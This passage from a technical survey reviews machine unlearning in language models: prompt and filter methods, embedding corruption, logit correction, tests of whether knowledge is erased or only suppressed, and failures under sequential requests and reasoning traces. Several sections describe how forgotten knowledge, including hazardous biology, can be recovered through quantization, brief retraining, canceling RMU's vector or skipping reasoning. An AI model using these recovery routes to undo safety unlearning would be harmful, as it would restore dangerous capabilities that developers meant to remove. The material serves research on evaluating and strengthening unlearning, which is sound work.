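The simplest method is to put an instruction before every question, telling the model, for example, that it knows nothing about Hina Ameen and must answer any question about her incorrectly. This works only if the model follows instructions well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, gave Llama-2-7B such an instruction naming 20 TOFU authors. Word overlap with the correct answers fell from 97% to 50% for these authors, but it also fell from 90% to 26% for real authors, whom the instruction didn't mention.

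Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) found in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* that a one-line instruction didn't change the model's TOFU answers. Asking Llama-2-7B to reply as if it had never known the Harry Potter books halved its familiarity score, though 20 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning worked better. Larger models did better with the same prompt, and GPT-4 did best, by refusing to discuss the books. But the prompt cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%, worse than guessing.

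### Putting altered examples in the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses this to weaken a model's memory of something. For Hina Ameen, the prompt would begin with a question about her and a wrong answer taken from another question, followed by a few correctly answered questions and then the user's own. The wrong answer lowers the model's confidence in the right one, while the correct examples limit the effect on everything else. Two correct examples were too few, and four or six worked best.

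Pawelczyk and colleagues measured success with a statistical test meant to distinguish unlearned examples from ones the model never saw. On classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, their method beat gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons. The question-answering results were less convincing. At a 1% false alarm rate, the test detected 2.5% of ten target examples before unlearning and 1.4% afterward, where guessing would detect 1%. The examples were therefore barely detectable even before unlearning, and accuracy on other questions fell from 72.2% to 60.3%.

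The method also requires the company to keep the records it is supposed to delete, because they go into the prompt. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, argue that keeping this growing list violates privacy rules and that the list could leak. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that producing wrong answers isn't true forgetting, and that classification reveals little about what a model knows. Pawelczyk and colleagues present their method partly as a patch until the company can update or retrain the model.

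### Filtering questions and answers

An output filter lets the model write its answer about geology, detects that the answer concerns Hina Ameen, and sends the user a refusal instead. Thaker and colleagues compared four such filters on TOFU. Each cell in the table gives the share of questions about forgotten authors that the system refused, then the share of questions about the other authors that it answered correctly.

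| Filter | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, given the names | 95% / 99.8% | 97.5% / 99.6% | 92.2% / 99.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, given the names | 82.5% / 75.3% | 99.5% / 9.9% | 92.5% / 21.2% |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained final layer | 97% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 97% / 93% |
| Plain search for the names | 100% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 92% / 100% |

With ten names to check, the untrained Llama filter blocked almost everything. Training a single classification layer on top of it fixed most of this and needed only one GPU. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it had generated the fictional authors. A hospital could hardly use GPT-4 for patient records, since sending them to another company's model would itself be a privacy risk.

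An output filter can't assess a one-letter multiple-choice answer, so for WMDP the questions were filtered instead. Llama-2-7B was first used to classify whether a question concerned subjects such as biology or computing, and then whether it would suit a general college exam. If it wouldn't, the system told Zephyr-7B to give a random wrong answer. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 47.5%, a far smaller drop than with RMU. But the filter preserved more virology accuracy, which fell only from 52.4% to 48.2%, whereas RMU cut it to about the level of guessing. The filter needed no training, but it missed many hazardous questions, which was its main weakness.

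### Corrupting the question before the model reads it

A refusal shows that the company has blocked something, and a retrained model would seldom refuse. Embedding-corrupted prompts (ECO), a method from Liu and colleagues, therefore uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions and corrupts them before the model answers. The model receives each token as a vector of numbers called an embedding. When the classifier flags the question about Hina Ameen, a second classifier finds her name, and ECO adds noise to the name's embeddings or sets some of their entries to zero. The model then answers a question about someone it can't identify, and may invent a genre. Questions that the classifier doesn't flag reach the model unchanged.

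The developer has to choose the strength of the corruption, σ. Let d(σ) be the gap between the model's score on corrupted questions and the score expected of a retrained model, such as 25% on a four-choice test. ECO estimates the slope of d from two trials and adjusts σ:

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}=\sigma-\eta\,\frac{d(\sigma+\mu)-d(\sigma-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

If the gap is 14 points at σ = 0.9 and 10 points at σ = 1.1, the slope is −20, and a step size η of 0.01 raises σ from 1 to 1.2. Estimating the slope this way requires only the model's outputs, so the developer doesn't have to compute gradients through a very large network.

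Liu and colleagues tuned σ on Zephyr-7B with 100 synthetic questions and reused that value on 100 models with up to 236 billion parameters. The table compares ECO with an instruction to answer incorrectly.

| Model | WMDP biology: original | Instruction | ECO | MMLU: original | Instruction | ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.2% | 63.2% | 24.7% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 58.9% |
| Yi-34B | 76.2% | 43.0% | 25.9% | 72.8% | 61.0% | 72.8% |
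| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | 71.6% | 46.4% | 25.0% | 67.7% | 61.9% | 67.7% |
| Mixtral-8x22B (141B) | 77.3% | 56.4% | 26.7% | 73.9% | 69.8% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2 (236B) | 76.5% | 54.4% | 23.2% | 74.7% | 71.2% | 74.7% |

MMLU accuracy doesn't change because the original model answers every question that the classifier lets through. These scores therefore mainly measure how well the classifier recognizes exam questions from WMDP.

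On TOFU, ECO came very close to the retrained model. With 20 authors to forget, zeroing out entries gave Llama-2-7B a forget quality of 0.97 and reduced utility only from 0.626 to 0.624. The result depended on the kind of corruption. In a separate comparison without tuning for each variant, zeroing out scored at least 0.98 on this task, while random noise scored below 0.01.

On one A100 GPU, the classifiers added only 3 to 21 milliseconds per prompt in most tasks, less than 1% of the time it took to continue a passage from a novel. Questions about forgotten TOFU authors took about twice as long, 164 milliseconds instead of 79, because of the search for names. The delay doesn't grow with the size of the main model.

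### Correcting the logits with a smaller model

Other methods let the model read the question normally and change the logits it produces. In δ-unlearning, the method of Huang and colleagues, a developer takes two identical copies of a small model and trains one of them to forget. The difference between their logits then corrects the large model:

$$z=z_{\text{large}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{small, unlearned}}-z_{\text{small, original}})$$

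Suppose the large model gives "geology" a logit of 9 and "mythology" 6. Unlearning changes the small model's logits from 8 to 4 for "geology" and from 5 to 6 for "mythology". Adding these changes to the large model's logits (α = 1) gives 5 and 7, so the model answers mythology. Adding half of each change (α = 0.5) gives 7 and 6.5, so it still answers geology. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked about Hina Ameen's genre. The answer was geology at α = 0.2 and 0.5, mythology at 1, and increasingly gibberish at 2 and 5.

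One test of δ-unlearning used two 7-billion-parameter models to correct Llama-2-13B and compared this with fine-tuning the large model directly, at the same level of forgetting. With gradient ascent as the forget loss, δ-unlearning preserved more knowledge of real authors (a word-overlap score of 75.0, compared with 52.3 for direct fine-tuning) but less of the invented authors that the model was meant to remember (41.0 compared with 51.2). The two smaller models also more than double the number of parameters used for each answer, though the relative increase is smaller when the main model is much larger. The method doesn't need access to the large model's weights, but it does need its logits, which some providers have begun to restrict.

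*Unlearning from Logit Difference* (ULD), the method in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, trains an assistant to do the opposite of forgetting. The assistant learns the forget set and learns to give every token the same probability on other text. Subtracting its logits then lowers the forgotten answers:

$$z=z_{\text{original}}-\alpha\,z_{\text{assistant}}$$

If the assistant gives "geology" a logit of 5 and "mythology" a logit of 0, the logits of 9 and 6 become 4 and 6 at α = 1. On a question about another author, it might give both words a logit of 2. The logits would then be 7 and 4, which are still 3 apart, so the probabilities don't change. Both of the assistant's training goals have a lower bound, so ULD avoids the runaway loss of gradient ascent. The assistant also doesn't need a retain set that covers everything worth keeping, because it never learned most of that knowledge.

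The assistant consists of the original model's first eight layers, its output layer and small trainable adapters, so ULD, unlike δ-unlearning, needs access to the original weights. Training took less than a third as long as NPO, and the assistant adds about a fifth to the parameters in use. Forget quality on TOFU was 0.99 with two authors to forget, 0.73 with ten and 0.48 with 20. Utility, an average score, stayed at 0.62 throughout, but word overlap for the remaining authors fell from 98% to 86% in the largest test. ULD depended on extra training text, made by paraphrasing the forget set and writing false versions of it. Without this text, forget quality with 20 authors was practically zero.

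More recent methods intervene while the model generates text. *SoK* describes one that retrieves stored content and uses it to block particular answer tokens. For Hina Ameen, the stored content would include "geology". *GUARD* (2025) also restricts text during generation, and tests this on TOFU, the MUSE news articles and Harry Potter.

### Classifier errors, long prompts and long lists

A classifier can miss a forbidden question or flag a harmless one, and reducing one error often increases the other. Liu and colleagues studied a difficult case in which the WMDP classifier had 100 training questions each on biology and cybersecurity but only two on chemistry.

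| Decision rule | Hazardous questions missed | Ordinary questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if more likely hazardous than not | 26.8% | 18.5% |
| Tuned threshold | 27.2% | 0.3% |
| Conformal prediction | 12.5% | 8.4% |

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to decide when the classifier is too uncertain to rule out either label, and ECO treats those cases as hazardous. Better data helped more than any decision rule. With 100 synthetic questions on each subject and a tuned threshold, the classifier missed 0.9% of hazardous questions and flagged 0.7% of ordinary ones. With a million ordinary prompts a day, those false flags would still disrupt 7,000 answers daily.

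Critics found that an early WMDP classifier had relied on the line naming the exam subject, so Liu and colleagues removed that line, generated 3,000 more questions and trained a new classifier. They also tested the TOFU classifier on reworded questions. It missed 1.5% of them, and 0.5% after training on more varied prompts. These tests didn't include questions that combine a forgotten author with a remembered one, which ECO had failed in the earlier benchmark study.

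Long prompts are harder to check because the classifier reads only a limited number of tokens. Liu and colleagues suggest screening the whole prompt in overlapping sections and flagging it if any section looks forbidden. This takes more computation, and a long harmless document would give the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm.

In-context unlearning adds text to the prompt for each deletion, so the prompt grows with the number of targets. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested at most 20 deletions. A name search can handle a long list with little compute, but it will also block information about other people with the same name. Thaker and colleagues think a large number of requests may be a reason to prefer fine-tuning, and they suggest using prompts to hide the data until the company can fine-tune the model.

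### Does controlling the output count as unlearning?

Liu and colleagues aim for what they call weak unlearning, in which the system's outputs, rather than its weights, resemble a retrained model's. Thaker and colleagues argue that this can be enough when users have access only to a hosted service. They add that no one has shown that it is reliably harder to extract data from fine-tuned models than from filtered ones, and that most benchmarks examine only outputs. By contrast, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* treats removing data's influence and suppressing outputs as different goals, and warns that confusing them leads to mistakes about what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

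Whether a filter is enough depends on what the company has to do. If it must stop giving users Hina Ameen's details or the text of a song, a reliable filter could do that sooner than retraining. If it must erase stored data, a filter leaves the model unchanged. Some of these methods also create new copies of the data. A company using ULD would respond to Hina Ameen's request by building and keeping a second model trained to know the facts about her. A list of blocked names is less intrusive, but it is still personal data.

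Easy reversal is useful when a request was mistaken, but it also lets the company restore the information whenever it likes. Liu and colleagues warn that a provider could use the same technique to hide inconvenient facts from the public, and they call for audits.

Anyone who can download the weights can run the model without these controls, as with run-time guardrails based on sparse autoencoders. Thaker and colleagues answer that unlearning private data after release achieves little anyway, since older copies still contain the data. This is a fair point about models already in circulation, but a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge before first publishing the weights still has to change them or leave the material out of training.

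## What unlearning changes inside the model

A filter leaves the model's knowledge in place by design, while methods that change the weights are supposed to erase it rather than suppress it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give erasure an exact meaning. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose the true year were 1949, and a developer trained a model on that and then made it forget the date. If unlearning erases dates, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model that learned and forgot 1948. Write Y for the true answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning procedure. Erasure then requires

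$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge. Researchers can't calculate this quantity for a large model, so they look for indirect signs.

### What erasure and suppression predict

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a model's activations. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's output layer to the activations of an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Activation patching copies activations from one model into another and measures how the answer changes. Researchers can also compare the weights before and after unlearning, or measure how quickly the model relearns the fact.

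| Test | If the fact is gone | If the model suppresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or logit lens | Finds no more than in a retrained model | Finds the fact in earlier layers but not in the output |
| Activation patching | The unlearned model's activations don't help the original model answer | They still help |
| Weight comparison | The weights that store the fact have changed | Those weights are nearly the same, and others have changed |
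| Relearning | As slow as teaching a model that never knew the fact | Much faster |

### Stored concepts and how the model retrieves them

*Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examines the value vectors that an MLP's neurons add to its output. Applying the model's output layer to a vector shows which tokens it promotes. For one vector in Llama-2-7B, the top tokens include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog" and "wand". The researchers collected 285 such concept vectors from Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, keeping a vector only if adding noise to it changed the model's answers about its concept much more than its answers about other concepts.

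They then unlearned the concepts with several methods. The table gives results for Llama. Its last two columns measure word overlap with the original model's answers, where 1 means no change.

| Method | Overlap in the vector's top 200 tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
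| MEMIT, which edits facts in MLPs | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Damaging only the concept vector | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

An overlap of 0.98 means only about two of the 200 tokens changed. The fine-tuning methods therefore changed the answers a great deal but barely changed the concept vectors. The last row is less clear, because damaging a single vector changed answers about other concepts nearly as much as answers about its own concept. The benchmark also includes only concepts with an identifiable vector, and unlearning may have altered other weights that store the same knowledge.

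If the vectors are intact, something else must have changed. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for it by putting parts of the original model back into models unlearned with DPO or gradient difference, five neighboring layers at a time. Their recovery score is

$$1-\frac{\text{error after restoring the part}}{\text{error before}}$$

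where the error is the mean squared difference from the original model's logits. If restoring a part reduces the error from 10 to 2, the score is 0.8.

Restoring the value vectors scored below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the attention outputs scored over 0.3, and restoring the neurons' activations in the last two or three layers scored at least 0.8. Restoring the attention outputs and activations together reached 0.9. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning changes how the model retrieves knowledge without changing the stored knowledge.

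The value-vector result supports the first half of this conclusion well. The high scores for restored activations are weaker evidence, because these activations come from the original model, which has already retrieved the answer by its last layers. Restoring them may therefore supply the fact to the unlearned model. Putting the same activations into a retrained model would show how much of the recovery this explains.

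### How deep the change goes

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also finds that the change occurs late in the network. It compares activations for the same text before and after unlearning. They stay very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and then diverge sharply.

The depth score in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* uses a retrained model as its reference. Researchers copy the retrained model's activations at one layer into the original model and record how far the log probability of the correct answer falls. They repeat this with the unlearned model's activations and divide the second drop by the first. In one example with the answer "historical fiction", the log probability fell by 1.30 with the retrained model's activations at layer 13 and by 0.30 with the unlearned model's, for a ratio of 0.23. The final score is a weighted average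 over layers and questions. A score of zero means the knowledge is intact, and one means it is as absent as in the retrained model.

The paper calculated this score for Llama-3.2-1B after removing 20 TOFU authors, using the settings for each method that did best on other measures.

| Method | Depth score |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.87 |
| AltPO | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 |
| RMU | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
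| Gradient difference | 0.52 |
| Plain refusal training | 0.25 |

A cutoff of 0.77 best separated models that had seen the forget data from models that hadn't, so only UNDIAL and AltPO clearly pass. Depth also varied between questions. In one model trained to say "I don't know", the score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for all others, including those about names and book titles. The paper suggests that "I don't know" works as a denial of a yes-or-no answer but is unrelated in meaning to a book title.

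Measured erasure also depends on the tool. On the "historical fiction" example, the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80, while patching gave 0.21. Unlearning can distort activations so that the output layer can't read them directly, even though the layers in between still can.

These middling depth scores seem to conflict with the concept vectors, which hardly changed. The kind of knowledge may explain part of the difference, since the concept vectors hold knowledge from the original training, whereas TOFU models learn about their fictitious authors in a short round of fine-tuning. The strength of unlearning probably matters too. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) tests models at points along a straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. On MUSE, models first lose the ability to repeat passages word for word, and their knowledge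 of the content declines only further along the line. A mild run could therefore suppress a fact that a stronger run of the same method would partly erase.

### Added noise, refusal or missed cues

RMU pushes activations on forget text toward a random vector, so its effect should resemble noise. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* confirms this for Zephyr-7B, whose activation vectors suddenly become longer at the layer RMU targets. Canceling the added vector made the model coherent again and closed about 71% of the accuracy gap to the original model on hazardous biology questions and 45% on cybersecurity questions. The remaining loss may have occurred because RMU redirected neurons that used to help with these subjects, but the researchers' attempts to check this were inconclusive.

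In a comment on *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, one of RMU's developers asked whether to call the method unlearning or a robust form of refusal. A reply described refusal as a classifier on top of an intact capability. RMU only partly fits that description, because canceling the vector it adds restored much of the knowledge but not all of it.

Some models seem instead to respond less to the words in a prompt that cue a fact. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much each word of a prompt influenced the answer, across six unlearning methods and three models. Unlearning weakened the influence of the keywords, and restoring that influence brought back much of the knowledge without any change to the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearning on TOFU suppresses the standard opening of an answer more than the name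 that follows. When the prompt already contained that opening, the rate of correct names was about 0.9 throughout unlearning.

### Detectable traces

Unlearning leaves traces that an observer can detect without asking about the forgotten subject. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to tell unlearned models from original ones. It was over 90% accurate even on answers to unrelated questions, and larger models were easier to detect. On Yi-34B, they found NPO's trace in the final layer and RMU's in an earlier layer but not the final one.

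An observer may also be able to tell which data a model has unlearned. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tested 258 unlearned models and identified examples from the forget set with up to 99% accuracy.

A trace of this kind shows that the model differs from a retrained one, but does not by itself show that the model could still give the answer. It can show both when unlearning makes the correct answer less likely than it would be in a model that had never learned it. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught GPT-2 the birth cities of invented people and then used NPO to remove some of them. The average log probability of the correct city was −9 in a model that had never learned it, but −33 and −36 in two unlearned models. About two-thirds of this difference was general damage, since probabilities also fell for people whom no model had learned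 about. The rest was specific to the forgotten people. By Deeb and Roger's definition this is not erasure, because an unusually low probability still reveals the correct answer.

### What returns after retraining or rounding

Deeb and Roger test for hidden knowledge with facts that don't reveal one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They make a model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. They then divide its accuracy by that of the original model after the same retraining. For Llama-3-8B, this ratio was at least 88% with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, across three sets of facts from the model's original training. These figures are for models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained questions.

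For invented birthdays the model had learned through fine-tuning, the ratio stayed high with RMU but fell below 35% with the other two methods. If the original model scored 90% on four-choice questions, guessing would give a ratio of 28%, so those two methods may have nearly erased the birthdays. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31% accuracy after retraining, so the retraining itself taught it little about the test questions.

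Deeb and Roger also checked that their test detects knowledge they knew was in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. They concede that the test could miss facts that are each hidden in a different place in the model.

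Quantization can undo unlearning. Developers often quantize a model to save memory, storing each weight with fewer bits, and four bits allow only 16 different values. If these values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both round to 0.5 and the change is lost. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that forgotten knowledge tends to return at four bits, while models stored with eight bits behave much like unquantized ones.

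Unlike retraining, rounding a model's weights can't teach it anything new, as long as the procedure doesn't use the forget text. Any knowledge that returns must therefore have been in the unlearned weights. A lack of recovery is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because rounding also damages knowledge. On the MUSE news articles, rounding lowered the original model's score for reproducing passages from 58.4 to 34.2.

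Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting reversible if brief retraining nearly restores accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set. In Yi-6B, gradient ascent with a KL penalty lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 66–71%, depending on the learning rate, and retraining brought it back to about 77%. They rarely saw irreversible forgetting that was limited to the target, and they describe the one case they found as only seemingly irreversible.

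This experiment retrained the model on the forget set itself, which may have taught it the material again. Xu and colleagues also rely on measures of how similar a model's activations are before and after unlearning. One of these measures, centered kernel alignment, scored only 0.65 when *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* tested whether it could separate models that had seen the forget data from models that hadn't. Chance is 0.5, and activation patching scored 0.97.

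### What a retrained model can settle

A probe can find information the model no longer uses. In an experiment from *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a small model recited a planted sentence with a probability of 1. Editing a single attention head reduced that probability to 0.00013, but a probe for signs of memorization remained 100% accurate. Someone with access to the weights might exploit what the probe detects, but the probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the model could still recite the sentence.

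A model can relearn quickly because it has related knowledge or is familiar with the test. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, used Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU and so had never seen TOFU's fictional authors. Training it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors made it noticeably better at questions about the others. Accuracy can also overstate how much knowledge a model has recovered. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* judged only 40–47% of recovered answers to be genuine, because the rest had contradictory reasoning or broken text.

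This objection doesn't explain every result. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on hazardous biology. After training on five examples from the retain set, too few to teach a model that much biology, it scored 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%.

Even a retrained model can appear to contain hidden knowledge. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and could restore most of the forgotten classes by adjusting activations. They report that restoration also worked well on models retrained without the class from a pretrained checkpoint, because those models had already learned the relevant features during general pretraining. A high restoration rate is therefore evidence of failed unlearning only if it exceeds the rate for a retrained model.

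Kaleem makes this comparison for several tests. He built models that had never learned the birth cities, and models that certainly still contained them because he froze the lower layers and unlearned only in the upper ones. The table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten person scores higher in the tested model than in the model that never learned the cities, so 0.5 means no difference.

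| Test | Known suppression | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Improvement on some facts after relearning others | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

Ordinary questions did not detect the known suppression, with scores of 0.52 to 0.55, but all three internal tests did. These tests gave conflicting results for real unlearning methods. After RMU, the probe found almost nothing, yet the model relearned the cities much faster than a model that had never been taught them, so a probe at chance level is poor evidence of erasure. The relearning result for NPO is weaker because it is close to 0.5 and is based on 48 people and a single never-taught model.

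The comparison also has to include prompts that weren't used in training. According to *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026), scoring methods by how closely they match a retrained model's outputs on the training prompts can favor a method that leaves knowledge in the model.

If an unlearned model relearns no faster than one retrained without the removed facts, related knowledge is enough to explain any recovery. Faster relearning can't be explained by related knowledge alone, because both models have it. The unlearning run itself might contribute, since it trains on the forgotten names and answers. Running the same unlearning on a model that was never taught the facts would test for this. Such comparisons are affordable for invented people and small models, but for hazardous biology in a large model, they would require paying for another full training run and deciding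 which documents to leave out.

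## Repeated requests, reasoning models and models that process images

Most unlearning results so far come from handling a single request on a text-only model. A company is likely to receive deletion requests every week, and its model may accept photographs or reason at length before answering. Repeated requests, images and reasoning each add ways for unlearning to fail that don't appear with a single text-only request.

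| Setting | Methods tested | Model size in the main tests | Failures specific to the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests | Gradient-based, preference-based, refusal training, switchable adapters | 7 billion parameters | Damage builds up, and earlier targets can return |
| Reasoning models | Gradient-based, preference-based, refusal training, RMU, run-time correction | 7–14 billion | The written reasoning leaks the answer or breaks down |
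| Models that process images | Gradient-based, preference-based, refusal training, RMU, pruning, prompts | 7–8 billion | A photo still leads to the facts, or typed facts disappear while the face stays familiar |

### One large batch or a sequence

A company can process deletion requests in batches or handle each one as it arrives, but privacy law limits how long it can wait. *MUSE* gives the example of Alice, who asks for deletion under the GDPR, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. The company has 30 days to fulfil each request, so it must unlearn Alice's data first and then run the method again on the resulting model to unlearn Bob's.

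A large batch of requests is hard to unlearn because it overlaps with more of what the model should keep. When requests are handled one at a time, each run starts from a model that earlier runs have damaged. If every run preserves 95% of some ability, about 36% of it remains after 20 runs. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this if it compares the model with the version from just before the latest request, because it then preserves the earlier damage too. Forgotten data can also return, because a later run changes weights that the earlier forgetting may depend on, and its loss has no term that keeps the earlier data forgotten.

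In an early test by Jang and colleagues, unlearning in four small batches did almost no harm. *MUSE* reports worse results on news articles with Llama-2-7B, using gradient ascent and NPO, with and without a retain loss or KL penalty. The model's knowledge of the retained articles declined as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. It also fell substantially over four successive requests of 0.8 million tokens each. Jang and colleagues' batches held only about 6,400 tokens each, which may explain the difference.

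These tests measured what the model retained but didn't check whether the first articles stayed forgotten. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) adds that check.

### An adapter that switches on when needed

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, designed a method called O3 for sequences of requests. They train one low-rank adapter, shared by all requests, to give refusals or random answers. If W is a frozen weight matrix, h its input, and A and B the adapter's two thin matrices, the layer's output for a prompt x is

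$$h'=Wh+w(x)\,ABh$$

The weight w(x) sets how strongly the adapter acts, and it rises when the prompt resembles something the model should forget.

A new request could overwrite the adapter's earlier training. To discourage this, O3 adds the penalty

$$\lVert A_{t-1}^\top A_t\rVert^2$$

where A with the subscript t − 1 is the matrix as the previous request left it. If that request used the direction (1, 0), using (0.6, 0.8) for the new one costs 0.36, while using (0, 1) costs nothing. The penalty thus encourages each request to change the layer's output in directions that the last one didn't use.

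Each request also gets its own detector, a small text encoder that measures how far a prompt is from the forget set at every layer. The model uses the highest weight that any detector assigns. Neither the adapter nor the detectors need a retain set.

Gao and colleagues tested O3 on Llama-2-7B with three successive TOFU requests, covering 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. The table gives accuracy after the first and third requests. SOUL is the second-order optimizer from Jia and colleagues.

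| Method | Forgotten authors, first → third | Real authors, first → third |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.0% → 85.3% | 89.0% → 89.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 75.0% → 17.1% | 86.0% → 0% |
| Gradient difference | 78.1% → 16.5% | 86.7% → 0% |
| Gradient difference with SOUL | 43.7% → 17.4% | 85.3% → 77.0% |
| Refusal training with SOUL | 25.6% → 34.5% | 85.3% → 86.7% |
| O3 | 12.5% → 15.5% | 89.0% → 88.8% |

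Gradient ascent looked weak but safe after the first unlearning request. By the second, it had erased all measured knowledge of real authors. The requests also grew in size, so repetition may not be the only cause.

O3 did less well at forgetting how to classify users' requests. Accuracy on the material to forget started near 100% and fell to 10% at the first unlearning request, but only to 51% and 41% at the next two.

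O3 trains 20 million parameters instead of 6.8 billion and adds 5.6% to the computation needed to answer. The original weights never change and the adapter mostly stays off for unrelated prompts, which makes O3's excellent retention less surprising. Anyone with the weights can remove the adapter, just as they could remove a filter. The company also has to store numerical summaries of the deleted examples for the detectors, and the number of detectors grows with every request.

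### When the reasoning gives away the answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. If a user asks which genre Hina Ameen writes in, the model might mention her books on geology in the trace and then answer that it doesn't know. Unlearning that trains only on final answers can produce this result because it doesn't directly train the trace.

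In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added reasoning traces to TOFU. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question about an invented author to ask about a real one, collected DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the new question, and had GPT-4o write a similar trace for the invented author. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on the traces and answers.

Their answer score combines word overlap with the correct answer (R), similarity in meaning to the model's answer before unlearning (C), and how often the new answer implies the correct one (E). It is the harmonic mean of the three after subtracting each from one:

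$$\text{answer forgetting}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1-R}+\frac{1}{1-C}+\frac{1}{1-E}}$$

The reasoning measure matches each step of the reference trace with the most similar step in the new one, so the model can't improve its score by reordering the steps. It averages the word overlap and similarity across these pairs, then combines the averages with GPT-4o's rating of how much the trace reveals. Higher scores mean more forgetting on both measures.

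The table shows results for forgetting two authors.

| Method | Answer forgetting | Reasoning forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on answers | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Gradient ascent on reasoning | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gradient ascent on both | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Refusal in the answer only | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Short refusal in reasoning and answer | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
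| Reasoning rewritten to end in uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Training the model to refuse only in its answer gave the best answer score and the worst reasoning score. Gradient ascent worked better on the reasoning alone than on the answer, even when judged by the final answer, presumably because the model needs the reasoning steps to reach it. None of the methods worked well when there were more authors to forget. With 20, the reasoning score for the last method in the table fell to 0.18.

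Unlearned models can also reveal supposedly forgotten information when they skip their reasoning. Yoon and colleagues forced the unlearned models to skip their reasoning or to replace it with a remark that the question needed little thought. Some models that had seemed to forget then gave the old answers. After four passes of training with short refusals, for example, a model appeared to have forgotten completely when it reasoned normally, but not when it skipped the reasoning. A developer therefore has to test a reasoning model with its reasoning both on and off.

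### Suppressing the reasoning without destroying it

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, found the same leak with hazardous knowledge. They had another language model classify each reasoning trace on WMDP as irrelevant, which counts as safe, or as one of three kinds of leak: adding relevant knowledge, ruling out a wrong option or pointing to the right one. After RMU, 19.7% of traces leaked in an 8-billion-parameter model and 31.2% in a 14-billion-parameter one, although accuracy on the final answers was only about 31% in both. Forcing an empty trace, or penalizing words such as "wait" that often introduce another step, barely helped.

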